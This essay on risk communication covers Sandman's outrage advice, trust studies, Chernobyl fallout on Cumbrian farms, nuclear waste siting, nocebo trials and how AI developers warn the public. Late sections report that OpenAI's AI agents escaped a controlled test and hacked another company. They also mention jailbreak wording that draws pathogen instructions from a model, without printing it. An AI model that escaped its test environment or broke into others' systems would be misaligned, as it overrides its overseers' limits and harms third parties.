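Sandman tells companies to acknowledge past failures, and to keep doing so for longer than they would like. One client's plant emitted pollutants for years without a permit while local managers lied about it. The company dismissed the managers, told the regulator and paid a multi-million-dollar fine. Studies by the company, the government and a community group then found that the hazard had been very small. On Sandman's advice, the company said that it had merely been lucky, because it wouldn't have known if the emissions had been dangerous, and that it deserved the fine. Sandman (1999) says in *Managing Outrage* that the people affected decide when a company can put its mistakes behind it.

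Sandman's *Alerting and Reassuring* calls over-reassurance a nearly universal problem. For example, health officials try to be conscientious about what might go wrong with a vaccine, but their belief in it shows. Sandman recommends that companies in a dispute take the middle position, because critics can get away with giving a B-minus record an F, but the company can't get away with giving itself an A. This is good advice only for a company whose record is middling. If the evidence supports an A, claiming a B-minus will alarm people, and a company that deserves an F shouldn't claim a B-minus either.

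Sandman illustrates sharing control with the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation that Shell planned to sink at sea in 1995 despite protests led by Greenpeace. In *Advice on Making Nice*, Burton (1999) reports that Sandman thought Shell should say it believed sinking was safe, but admit that its judgment was suspect because sinking was by far the cheapest option. Under his proposal, Shell would then set aside the full cost of disposal on land and let environmental groups choose between spending it all on the Brent Spar and using some of it for other environmental work. Shell declined, so nobody knows whether this would have worked.

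Companies should also warn people about likely bad news. When Kendall asked Sandman how President George W. Bush had handled the risks of the Iraq war, Sandman said he thought Bush had sounded much too confident that the war would go well and end quickly. Sandman thought Bush should have said beforehand that the war would be long, difficult and expensive, that success wasn't guaranteed, and that people who thought the war wasn't worth it weren't foolish or unpatriotic. The ambulance company could tell residents before the launch that it expects about 20 urgent calls to go into the slow queue in the first year. Some residents might then oppose the contract, but the first misplaced call wouldn't surprise them.

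### Three experiments with angry neighbours

Most of this advice comes from consulting. Sandman writes that he bases his belief that outrage is important on two decades of consulting and "a scant handful" of studies. Consultants see only the clients who hire them, and can't see what would have happened if a client had ignored the advice. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993) does report three experiments that Sandman and his colleagues ran. In each, New Jersey residents read invented news stories about a local hazard and a government agency that behaved well or badly.

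In the first, 86 people read stories about leaking chemical barrels and a proposed incinerator. When the agency was secretive about the barrels, 85% said they would feel angry, compared with 42% when it was open. But they rated the risk only slightly higher when the agency was secretive (4.6 against 4.2 on a six-point scale), and that difference could have been due to chance. Perceived risk did not differ reliably between the incinerator stories. These readers had the stories at home and could look back at the facts.

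The second experiment used a much stronger contrast, and readers answered the questions without the story in front of them. In one version, the official handed out a list of the chemicals. In the other, he refused to name them because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway", and the residents were furious. On average, readers rated the risk 2.7 after the first version and 5.0 after the second.

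The researchers attribute this gap to outrage, since both versions contained the same official assurance of safety. But readers of the second version also had less information. If an official won't say what is in a leaking barrel, a resident can reasonably suspect it is dangerous. The experiment can't separate people who were just angry from people who treated the secrecy as evidence of danger.

In the third experiment, 595 people read a more realistic story about a toxic solvent spill. Perceived risk was slightly higher when the agency behaved badly and the neighbours were angry, at 14.2 rather than 13.4 on a combined scale from 3 to 18. This had no reliable effect on whether people would pay $500 to test their water. Readers of the angrier story also thought it contained less detail about health effects, although both versions contained the same amount.

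Making the spill about 100,000 times worse barely changed how serious people thought it was and had no effect on how worried they felt. Extra technical paragraphs made no difference either. But the test made it hard for numbers to influence readers, so these results are weaker evidence against relying on numbers than they seem. Readers didn't notice that the longer version was more detailed. Each of them also saw only one spill and, unlike the readers of a drug facts box, had nothing to compare it with.

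In the experiments, an agency's conduct affected how people judged a risk, sometimes strongly, but people's general attitude to pollution predicted their judgments better.

### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

Companies that behave badly need to know how quickly they can repair the damage. *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998) describes a survey in which people read 45 invented news events about a fictitious nuclear plant. They rated how much each event, by itself, would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. The bad events had much larger effects than the good ones. Slovic reported that the only good event with a substantial effect was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal power to shut the plant down.

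This pattern became known as the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) attributes conflicts over risk to the workings of participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust. He denies that public ignorance or irrationality causes these conflicts.

Part of the asymmetry may come from the events themselves. A cover-up is a definite event, while years of careful maintenance produce nothing to report. Good events as big as a cover-up are hard to find, so the list of 45 events may not compare good and bad ones fairly. The survey was also about a nuclear plant, which many people already distrusted.

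Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) tested how much that earlier distrust mattered in two surveys about the nuclear and food industries. Both the type of news and people's initial attitudes affected trust. Those who distrusted the industry at the start trusted it less after good news as well as bad. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found something similar in a British survey on genetically modified food. People with firm views interpreted events to fit those views, while those in the middle still gave more weight to bad news.

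A distrusted company should expect little credit for an apology or a good inspection. Supporters of a trusted company may explain away bad news that ought to worry them, a problem that is easier to miss. Covello and Sandman suggest that organisations should often stop trying to regain trust and learn to work without it, by accepting an obligation to prove their claims to their critics.

### The charge of manipulation

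Burton, writing for the newsletter *PR Watch*, accuses Sandman of teaching companies to divide and tame their opponents. His best evidence is "Outrage", a program based on Sandman's theories that cost companies $3,000 a copy. The program sorted people by how much they cared and how much power they had. A company could deflect powerful people who didn't care, defeat those who cared but had no power, and dismiss those who neither cared nor had power. It had to give way only to people who cared and had power.

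Sandman also described the advisory panels that chemical companies set up near their plants. He said that former troublemakers who join them soon start "sounding a lot like industry apologists", and he called this outrage reduction, not co-optation. A former Dow Chemical executive advised companies to pick the first three or four members from the middle of local opinion and let them recruit the rest. When Shell held workshops with about 90 groups on a gas project in the Peruvian rainforest, the agenda covered how to carry out the project but not whether to go ahead with it.

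Sandman's main defence is that he tells clients to fix serious hazards, and that an apology can't replace a repair. He adds that outrage directs money to the wrong places, as when activists demanded a $60 million device that would have halved a one-in-a-million risk. Kendall asked whether calming people might take too much pressure off a company. Sandman replied that the danger was only short-term, because people who stop being angry about one hazard turn to another. He called this a law of conservation of outrage but gave her no evidence for it, and people worn down by a company may give up instead of turning to another hazard.

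His defence also depends on somebody knowing how large the hazard is. Sandman isn't a scientist, and he told Kendall that he relies on clients' documents, material from activists and government agencies, and, about once a year, a quick call to an outside expert. That may be enough for a well-studied pollutant. But an AI developer that practises outrage management has already assumed that the hazard is low or moderate, which many of its critics dispute.

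After a company has dealt with people's anger, outsiders can check what those people believe about the risk, even though they can't observe the company's motives. Suppose the ambulance company holds several friendly meetings and residents become much calmer. If residents still expect about 1 urgent call in 1,000 to go into the slow queue, the company has treated them better without misleading them. But if they now think the software has no faults, the company has over-reassured them, even if its apologies were sincere.

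Critics can also check what the company gave up. Sandman, in *Effective Communication About Risk to People*, advises companies to admit when their critics are right and to be candid about who holds power. A panel that can delay the launch shares control. If it can only comment on the leaflet, the company should tell its members that before they join. Sandman's advice to "acknowledge your prior misbehavior" chiefly covers faults already on the public record, and he tells clients with undiscovered crimes to see a lawyer first. Volunteering a fault nobody else has found is another useful sign, because it gives critics information they couldn't have got by being angry.

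One of Covello and Sandman's favourite cases is from the late 1980s, when medical waste washed up on beaches. New Jersey officials kept saying that the waste wasn't dangerous, and the public kept answering that it was disgusting. Rhode Island's health commissioner also said that the health risk was negligible, but he agreed that the waste was intolerable and promised to stop it at any cost. The public then began to ask whether stopping the waste was worth so much money. Covello and Sandman recommend sharing people's concerns, and even exaggerating them, so that people feel free to see the other side. The commissioner was being honest if he was prepared to spend the money, but if he made the promise only because he expected people to talk him out of it, he was manipulating them, even though they ended up with an accurate idea of the risk.

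## Give the public a part in the decision

Rhode Island's commissioner listened to the public, but he made the decision about the beaches himself. Some critics of risk communication object to this. They think a company that has already made its decision and only wants help explaining it has set itself the wrong task.

Their argument starts from the difference between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Suppose the ambulance company can adjust how cautious its software is. On the current setting, 1 urgent call in 1,000 goes into the slow queue. On a more cautious setting, only 1 in 4,000 would, which would mean about 5 misplaced calls a year in the third city instead of 20. But more calls about minor injuries, such as sprained ankles, would then go into the fast queue, and everyone in it would wait another 40 seconds. The engineers can measure both effects, but they can't determine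 by testing which setting is better, because that depends on how people weigh a few grave mistakes against many small delays. The residents have a better claim to choose than the engineers do, because they will live with the result.

If the public should have a part in the decision, a resident can understand every number in a company's leaflet and still object that the company had no right to choose for her. In 1989, a National Research Council committee redefined risk communication as an exchange, but held that being open with outsiders does not give them a right to decide.

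### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

People who live with a risk may also know things that experts don't. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, by the sociologist Brian Wynne (1992), describes interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after the Chernobyl accident. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto British hills. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the worst areas, and scientists assured farmers that the ban would last about three weeks. Farmers could cope with that, because few hill lambs are ready to sell before late August.

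*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains the choice of three weeks. Lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. Samples of Cumbrian lamb had contained 1,500 becquerels of radioactivity per kilogram, above the legal limit of 1,000. After 21 days on clean grass, a lamb that started at 1,500 would fall to about 450 (1,500 × 0.5^(21/12)).

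But the grass took up caesium from the soil, and the lambs ate it again. The scientists had assumed that the soil would hold the caesium, as lowland clay does, but hill soil is mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions originally covered about 9,000 farms and more than 4 million sheep across the UK, and the last ended in 2012.

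The experts also gave advice that any hill farmer could have corrected. They told farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass until the caesium fell. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer told Wynne that it would "be reduced to a desert in days". An official mentioned straw as feed, but the farmers had never known a sheep to eat straw. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots on the hillside to test whether a clay called bentonite would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition in the plots, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given.

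These mistakes cost the farmers money. The government soon let them sell contaminated sheep marked with paint, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Lowland farmers bought them, waited for the caesium to clear, and sold them at a large profit. Hill farmers who took the experts' advice and kept their lambs ran short of grass, then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the required period.

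After that, many farmers did not believe the scientists about where the caesium came from either. They suspected Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where a 1957 reactor fire had spread caesium over much of the same area. The scientists insisted that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from there, and the rest from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of it were also wrong. But when farmers asked the ministry for hilltop measurements from before 1986, it sent them figures for other places or later dates.

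The farmers could have fixed the grazing advice and the bentonite experiment, but they weren't experts on how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had understood this and had warned the government at the time. If so, the most serious mistake came from ignoring other scientists, and a farmers' panel might not have caught it.

Relations improved over the following years, as farmers helped measure their own sheep and discussed the readings with local officials and scientists. Nisbet reports that for two decades those involved overwhelmingly favoured checking every sheep from the restricted areas before sale or slaughter, which also maintained shoppers' confidence in the meat. The controls ended only after the Food Standards Agency calculated that people who ate a lot of this lamb would receive a dose of at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a reference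 level of 1. The farmers had good commercial reasons to keep the checks, but their support did not show how dangerous the lamb was.

### Analysis and deliberation

The National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) proposes combining expert and local knowledge through analysis and deliberation. Analysis means establishing facts by systematic methods, such as measurement and modelling. Deliberation means discussion among experts, officials and the people affected about what to analyse and what the results mean. The book recommends that each inform the other from the start, because analysts can get the science right and still answer a question that nobody needed answered.

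The ambulance company might follow the procedure like this:

1. Before doing more tests, it asks dispatchers and residents what worries them. A nurse asks about people having a stroke, who often slur their words.
2. The engineers test recordings of slurred speech and find that the software puts 1 urgent call in 50 into the slow queue.
3. The group discusses this result, and a dispatcher suggests an option that the company had not considered, which is to send every slurred call straight to a human.
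4. The engineers estimate how much longer other callers would then wait, and the group meets again.

If the company had finished its analysis before consulting anyone, it would have published "1 in 1,000" without learning who was most at risk.

The committee wanted organisations to include affected people at every step by default, and to require anyone who wanted to exclude them to justify doing so. It also recommended paying for travel and technical help for people who can't afford them. But the procedure is meant for understanding a risk, and does not by itself give anyone a vote on what to do.

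The evidence for public participation was thin at first, and the National Academies admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of the examples. A later National Research Council review, summarised in *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), found substantial evidence that participation is more likely to improve American agencies' environmental decisions than to harm them. It also found that some agencies had used participation to steer critics into harmless activities, and that consulting people only as a formality increased distrust.

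### Where to bury nuclear waste

Supporters of local consent often contrast Yucca Mountain with Finland and Sweden. In 1986 the US Department of Energy had three candidate sites for a nuclear waste repository, according to the University of Nevada, Reno. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, and most Nevadans and their political leaders opposed the project from then on. By the time the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future published its *Report to the Secretary of Energy* in 2012, the government had spent more than 20 years and billions of dollars on the project and then suspended it.

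Finland began looking for a site in 1983 and investigated four in detail. All four were technically suitable, so the waste company, Posiva, could choose one where it was welcome. It chose the island of Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki, which had at first vetoed the idea. Eurajoki's council voted in favour by 20 to 7, and in 2001 the Finnish parliament agreed by 159 to 3. *Nadie lo había hecho antes* (OKdiario, 2026) reports that the government granted the world's first operating licence for a repository of this kind on 22 October 2026.

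Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, drilled test holes around the country until local opposition made it stop in 1985. In 1992 it wrote to all of the roughly 290 municipalities to ask for volunteers. Two agreed to a study, then voted in referendums to go no further. SKB turned to places that already had nuclear facilities. One of them, Tierp, dropped out, while Östhammar and Oskarshamn agreed to detailed studies and kept the right to refuse the repository. In 2009 SKB chose Forsmark, near Östhammar, for its better geology. The two communities had agreed beforehand that the one not chosen would get about 75% of the compensation, since the other would also get the jobs.

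These cases differed from Nevada in more than consent. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had reactors, and much of Finland's spent fuel was already on the island. Nevada has no nuclear power station. Neither Finland nor Sweden has an equivalent of an American state government, which can fight a project that a town wants. The American programme also suffered from rigid deadlines and unreliable funding. The Las Vegas Sun mentions rural counties near Yucca Mountain that supported the site while the governor opposed it. If the nearest county alone had held a veto, as in Finland, the project might have gone ahead.

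A repository in New Mexico is a fairer comparison, because it is in the same country. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, which takes waste from weapons production, had the support of leaders in nearby Carlsbad from the early 1970s. It opened years late, after long negotiations with the state, and had run for more than a decade when the Blue Ribbon Commission reported. The Commission thought local support was the crucial difference from Yucca Mountain. But in Utah, the Goshute tribe worked with several utilities on a plan to store spent fuel on its reservation, and the state opposed the plan and delayed it in court. Consent from the people nearest the site therefore helps a great deal in America, but may not be enough.

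These comparisons also measure whether a repository was built, not whether local people understood the risk. A council may vote yes because it wants the jobs. Eurajoki's vote also could not settle whether the repository was safe. Long after the vote, Posiva changed the type of clay meant to help contain the waste. STUK, the Finnish regulator, explained publicly in *Käytetyn ydinpolttoaineen loppusijoitus voi alkaa, kun se tiedetään turvalliseksi* ("Disposal can begin once it is known to be safe") that Posiva still had to show that the new clay would work, and that the review was running late partly because of such changes.

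### What AI developers have asked the public

AI developers have asked the public mostly about how chatbots should behave. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of collecting public views. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot and suggest their own. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with those Anthropic already used. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

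In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge possible answers to difficult requests. It compared their judgments with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The judgments mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not.

Both exercises changed something, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to act on. In *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, the Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2008 reviewers, who called "the power to define the questions" critical. Neither company asked participants about the decisions on residual risk: whether it should release a model, and how likely a catastrophic misuse would have to be before it should hold one back.

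A developer can't consult people properly about how much risk to accept until it has proposed an amount. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable definition, and it was often unclear who could make or veto a decision to pause. The scores involve some judgement and cover what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. Still, critics have much less to challenge in a word like "acceptable" than they had in Britain's published nuclear limits.

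### Cost, speed and who counts as the public

Participation takes time and money, and opponents of a project can keep asking for more analysis just to delay it. In 1996 a National Academies committee conceded both points but argued that leaving people out also causes delay, because they go to court and attack the technical work when their real complaint is about something the analysts never studied. This is plausible for a waste repository, which a country builds once and which took Finland more than 40 years. It is harder to believe for an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

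The committee's advice on routine permits suggests a way round this. Developers could spend a year agreeing with the public what level of risk is tolerable and what evidence would show that a model meets it, then apply those standards quickly to each new model and review them at fixed intervals. Somebody would still have to check each release. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) calls for manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before its use becomes widespread, and for wider use of something like the review boards that approve experiments on human subjects. Those boards can decide in weeks, and American rules require them to include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution.

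Deciding who should speak for the public is also hard. Volunteers tend to be people with strong views and spare time. A random sample avoids that problem, and 1,000 people are enough to estimate what Americans think, but nobody authorised them to accept a risk for everyone else. Eurajoki's councillors had been elected, and voters who disliked the decision could remove them.

A general-purpose model may have no equivalent of Eurajoki, because a pathogen made with its help could kill people in countries where the developer has no customers. Giving every country a veto would let any one of them stop every release, but without vetoes the developer and its home government decide for everyone else. Elected governments could negotiate a limit together, though countries without AI companies would have little to bargain with. Developers and their customers can share decisions with the public more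 easily when a model has a specific use in one place. The third city, for example, can ask its residents whether they would rather have 15 fewer misplaced calls a year or a fast queue that is 40 seconds faster.

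## Say less

The ambulance company can't ask the residents of the third city which setting they prefer without telling all of them that its software sometimes puts urgent calls in the slow queue. Some people would advise it not to ask. A resident can't repair the software or predict whether it will misplace her own call, and she has no better number to ring. If hearing about the fault makes her hesitate to call an ambulance, the company has harmed her by telling her. On this view, the company should work on the fault and tell residents about it only when it can give them something to do, such as asking for a human dispatcher if the patient's speech is slurred.

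People can favor saying less without thinking the public is stupid. The British committee that warned about the pill in 1995 also advised women to keep taking it, but many stopped, and thousands of extra abortions probably followed. If officials had instead written privately to doctors, asking them to discuss older pills at each woman's next appointment, many of those women might never have stopped.

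### Airline advertisements

Airlines kept quiet about danger for decades and prospered. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines followed unwritten rules about what an advertisement could show. They avoided mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Airlines do discuss safety in the compulsory onboard briefing, which many now present as a short film or a song.

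This division fits the advice well, because a passenger in her seat can learn where the exits are, while someone choosing a holiday can do nothing about mountains. But Popp's rules are evidence of what airlines believed about their customers. They don't show that a picture of a mountain would have lost any airline a booking.

Gioino's other example is a good argument against over-reassurance. In the 1980s, while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights, Pan Am ran a campaign insisting that it was safe. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. According to the aviation security expert Glen Winn, the disaster persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe". Gioino concludes that stating a fear about yourself is worse than saying nothing. But Pan Am had promised something it couldn't guarantee, not stated a fear, so we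 can learn little about candour from its experience.

### Side effects from a placebo

Medicine offers better evidence that talking about danger can do harm. The nocebo effect occurs when people develop unpleasant symptoms from a treatment because they expect to, rather than from its active ingredient. The term dates from 1961, according to *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity*, and researchers understand the effect's mechanism less well than the placebo effect's.

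*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in a British trial called SAMSON. The trial recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of symptoms, mostly muscle aches, that began within two weeks of starting. Each person received 12 bottles to use in random order, one a month for a year. Four contained a statin, four contained identical-looking placebos and four were empty. Neither the patients nor the staff treating them knew which tablets were real. Every day the patients scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone app, and could stop a month's tablets early if they felt too ill.

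| Type of month | Average symptom score | Months in which the patient stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 38 of 221 (17%) |
| Statin | 16.3 | 46 of 213 (22%) |

The small differences between placebo and statin could be due to chance. To express how much of the trouble came from taking a tablet at all, the researchers divided the extra symptoms on placebo by the extra symptoms on the statin:

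(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) = 7.4 ÷ 8.3 ≈ 0.9

About nine-tenths of the extra symptoms in the statin months also appeared when the tablets contained no drug. The researchers had planned to calculate this ratio for each patient, but some patients felt much the same on the statin as they did without tablets, and dividing by a number close to zero gave absurd results. They used the group's averages instead, so the ratio doesn't rule out that the drug caused a particular patient's aches.

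These patients did feel worse after taking tablets. Many had also stopped the tablets to see whether the symptoms went away, which seems like a sensible test. In the trial, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when patients stopped the statin, and on 60% when they stopped the placebo. The mistake was serious because most of the patients had been taking statins to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, and those patients had, on average, roughly a one-in-four risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years.

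*Why Do I Get Side Effects?* reports that a second trial, StatinWISE, randomised 200 patients. The trial also found little difference between statin and placebo, but it had no months without tablets, so it couldn't separate a nocebo effect from the aches people would have had anyway.

Neither trial compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't. Everyone in SAMSON had already felt ill on statins, and that experience may have made them expect symptoms more than any leaflet would. The trial shows that expecting harm can hurt people, but not how much of that harm withholding warnings would prevent.

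The trial also gives some support to telling people more. After it ended, a doctor and a nurse went through each patient's own results with them. Six months later, 30 of the 60 patients were taking statins again, although none had intended to restart when they joined. The trial had no comparison group for this, so some might have restarted anyway. Howard and colleagues point out that placebo-controlled trials with more than 80,000 participants had already found no excess of symptoms on statins, but such figures do little to reassure someone who feels ill. A patient's own year of scores may be more convincing, and if no one had explained the results, these patients would have gone on believing that the drug had hurt them.

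The comparison with technology is also imperfect, because expecting muscle pain can cause it, but the ambulance software won't misplace a call just because someone expects it to. A warning about software can still hurt people by making them miserable or changing what they do. Before printing the leaflet, the company can check for both by asking a few residents to read a draft and say how they feel and whether they would still call an ambulance.

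### Security and privacy

Even a company that wants to be open has good reasons to withhold some information. Suppose its engineers find that a phrase sends any call to the front of the fast queue. If they publish the phrase before they fix the fault, impatient callers will use it, and people having heart attacks will wait behind them. Security researchers face the same problem, so when they find a flaw in somebody else's software, they commonly tell the maker first and publish after an agreed period, often 90 days.

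For an AI developer, the equivalent is the exact wording that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen despite its safeguards. A delay may not be enough, because the same wording may work on other companies' models, or the developer may not know how to fix the weakness.

Privacy is another reason to say less. If a woman dies after the software puts her call in the slow queue, her neighbours could probably recognise her from her age, her street and the date. Her family may not want her medical history in the newspaper.

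Both reasons justify withholding details, but not hiding that the problem exists. The company can say that callers have a way to jump the queue, how often they have used it and when it expects to fix it, without printing the phrase. It can report that a patient died without identifying her. It can also show everything to an outside body, such as the city's health department, which can confirm that the public version is fair. One way to test a claim of secrecy is to ask who would suffer if the fact came out, because if only the company would, it is protecting its reputation.

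### Have executives' warnings turned people against AI?

The heads of AI companies have done the opposite of what airlines did. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned for years that AI could cause catastrophes and destroy jobs, and critics blame him and others for making the technology unpopular.

Amodei answered them in a long post on X on 15 August 2026. He accepts that AI is unpopular and that this matters a great deal, but denies that warnings are the main cause. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He thinks ordinary people have long suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to cheat them, and that AI is only the latest example. He doesn't expect cheerful advertising to help, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will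 work is actually curing cancer," he writes. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, Ma (2026) reports that he also complains that clips on social media exaggerate his gloom. He argues that honesty about risks is no worse for public trust than ignoring them, and may be better.

Ten days later, Gioino argued the opposite in Fortune, using her airline example. She thinks that by repeatedly linking Anthropic with safety, Amodei implies that the whole industry is unsafe. She cites the linguist George Lakoff, who observed that people told not to think of an elephant have to picture one first. In her view, engineers, investors and business customers take the warnings as a sign of diligence, while everyone else remembers only the danger.

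Gioino's best evidence is a television advertisement in which Anthropic showed a burning house, facial recognition scanning a crowd, and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he had thought it was satire. Viewers learn nothing from the advertisement about what could go wrong, how likely it is or what to do, so Anthropic could drop it without leaving anyone less informed. But Gioino applies the same criticism to Anthropic's safety framework and Amodei's public warnings, which at least make claims that readers can check or dispute.

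Amodei offers no measurements to support his explanation, and he has an obvious reason to prefer one that clears him. The decades-old distrust he points to also can't by itself explain why opinion got worse in the past year. Gallup (2026) reports that American attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled. Semafor reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

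Gioino's explanation also fits the same figures poorly. In May 2023 Amodei and Altman both signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but attitudes improved over the next two years. The two explanations could both be true. People who distrust AI companies may doubt their promises but believe their warnings, and the older distrust would then make each warning more powerful.

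### What Americans fear

In an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

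ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about particular dangers between 9 and 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC's account of the results:

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Share who see a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
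| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 33% |

Only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 13% that it would create many new jobs. Overall, 57% thought AI was bad for society, although half thought it was good for them personally.

It is hard to tell from these answers whether people's fears go beyond the evidence, because "high risk" doesn't mean any particular probability. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who agreed with him could reasonably call that a high risk, and so could someone who put the chance at 90%.

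People may also hold these beliefs without acting on them. In a June poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

### Why polls can't settle the dispute

To show that warnings changed people's minds, a researcher would need to know what the same people would have thought without the warnings. A poll can't provide this, and comparing polls from different months doesn't help much either.

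In February 2026, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The figure was 71% in May, according to YouGov (2026), and 64% in AP-NORC's October poll. The drop after May doesn't show that a summer of warnings calmed people down, because the pollsters asked different questions. Pew, for example, let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. The high February figure doesn't rule out the executives' warnings as a cause of concern either, because they had been warning people for years before that.

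The choice of question can even reverse the trend. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that the share of people who say AI worries them had fallen over three years to around 40%. Polls also conflict on age. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, while YouGov found that people over 65 were the most likely to say AI is moving too fast.

Even when one pollster repeats the same question, too much else happens between polls to isolate the effect of one announcement. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. In September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But OpenAI had also revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and an Anthropic researcher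 had just resigned over the danger to humanity. The rise may also be due to chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, sampling error alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

People also have reasons to dislike AI that don't depend on what executives say. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. The Straits Times' *More than half of the US says AI likely to harm them* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of that poll, says that public fears "mirror" warnings from the industry. They are similar, especially about jobs, but a worker who watches software take over part of her job will have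 the same fear without hearing it from Amodei.

An experiment would do better. Researchers could randomly assign several thousand people to read a real executive's warning, a promise about AI's benefits or an article on another subject, then question them that day and again a month later. They should ask about feelings and also ask for numerical estimates, such as how many people out of 100 in a certain job will lose it within five years. The control group will already have heard years of warnings, so the experiment would measure only the effect of one more. If the warning made people's views of AI more negative, the researchers would still have to find out whether it had brought their beliefs closer to the evidence or further from it.

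### Who speaks when the company doesn't

Airlines could leave danger out of their advertisements because others were responsible for informing the public about it. In the United States, the Air Commerce Act of 1926 had already required the Commerce Department to investigate the causes of civil air accidents and make them public. Today the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the airlines, publishes its findings on each crash, so passengers don't have to rely on an airline to explain what happened. Regulators can also ground an aircraft.

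Outsiders often can't see what happens in AI developers' tests. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, neither company knew at first, and the public learned from OpenAI that the agents were responsible. If an AI developer copies the airlines' silence before anyone has the powers of an accident investigator, the public may not hear about such incidents.

The rule that a company should speak only when people can act also lets the company decide too freely what counts as acting. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expects self-driving trucks to threaten his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. But he can vote, so a warning could do more than upset him. Two-thirds of Americans in the ABC poll thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Citizens can't ask for rules about a danger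 they haven't heard of, and a company may not want the rules they would ask for.

Staying silent also works only if the fault stays hidden. The ambulance company expects about 20 misplaced calls in its first year. If they come at random, the chance of at least one in the first month is about 80%. Once a family finds out that the company knew about the fault, residents have good reason to wonder what else it knows. Secrecy angered the New Jersey readers in Sandman's experiments and made the Cumbrian farmers more suspicious of Sellafield.

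Companies that stay silent about a risk sometimes avoid any consequences, but nobody can count how often, because those cases leave no scandal to study. Silence is most likely to work for very rare disasters. A developer might say nothing about a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe for years without an accident exposing it, and outsiders are least likely to discover such risks themselves.

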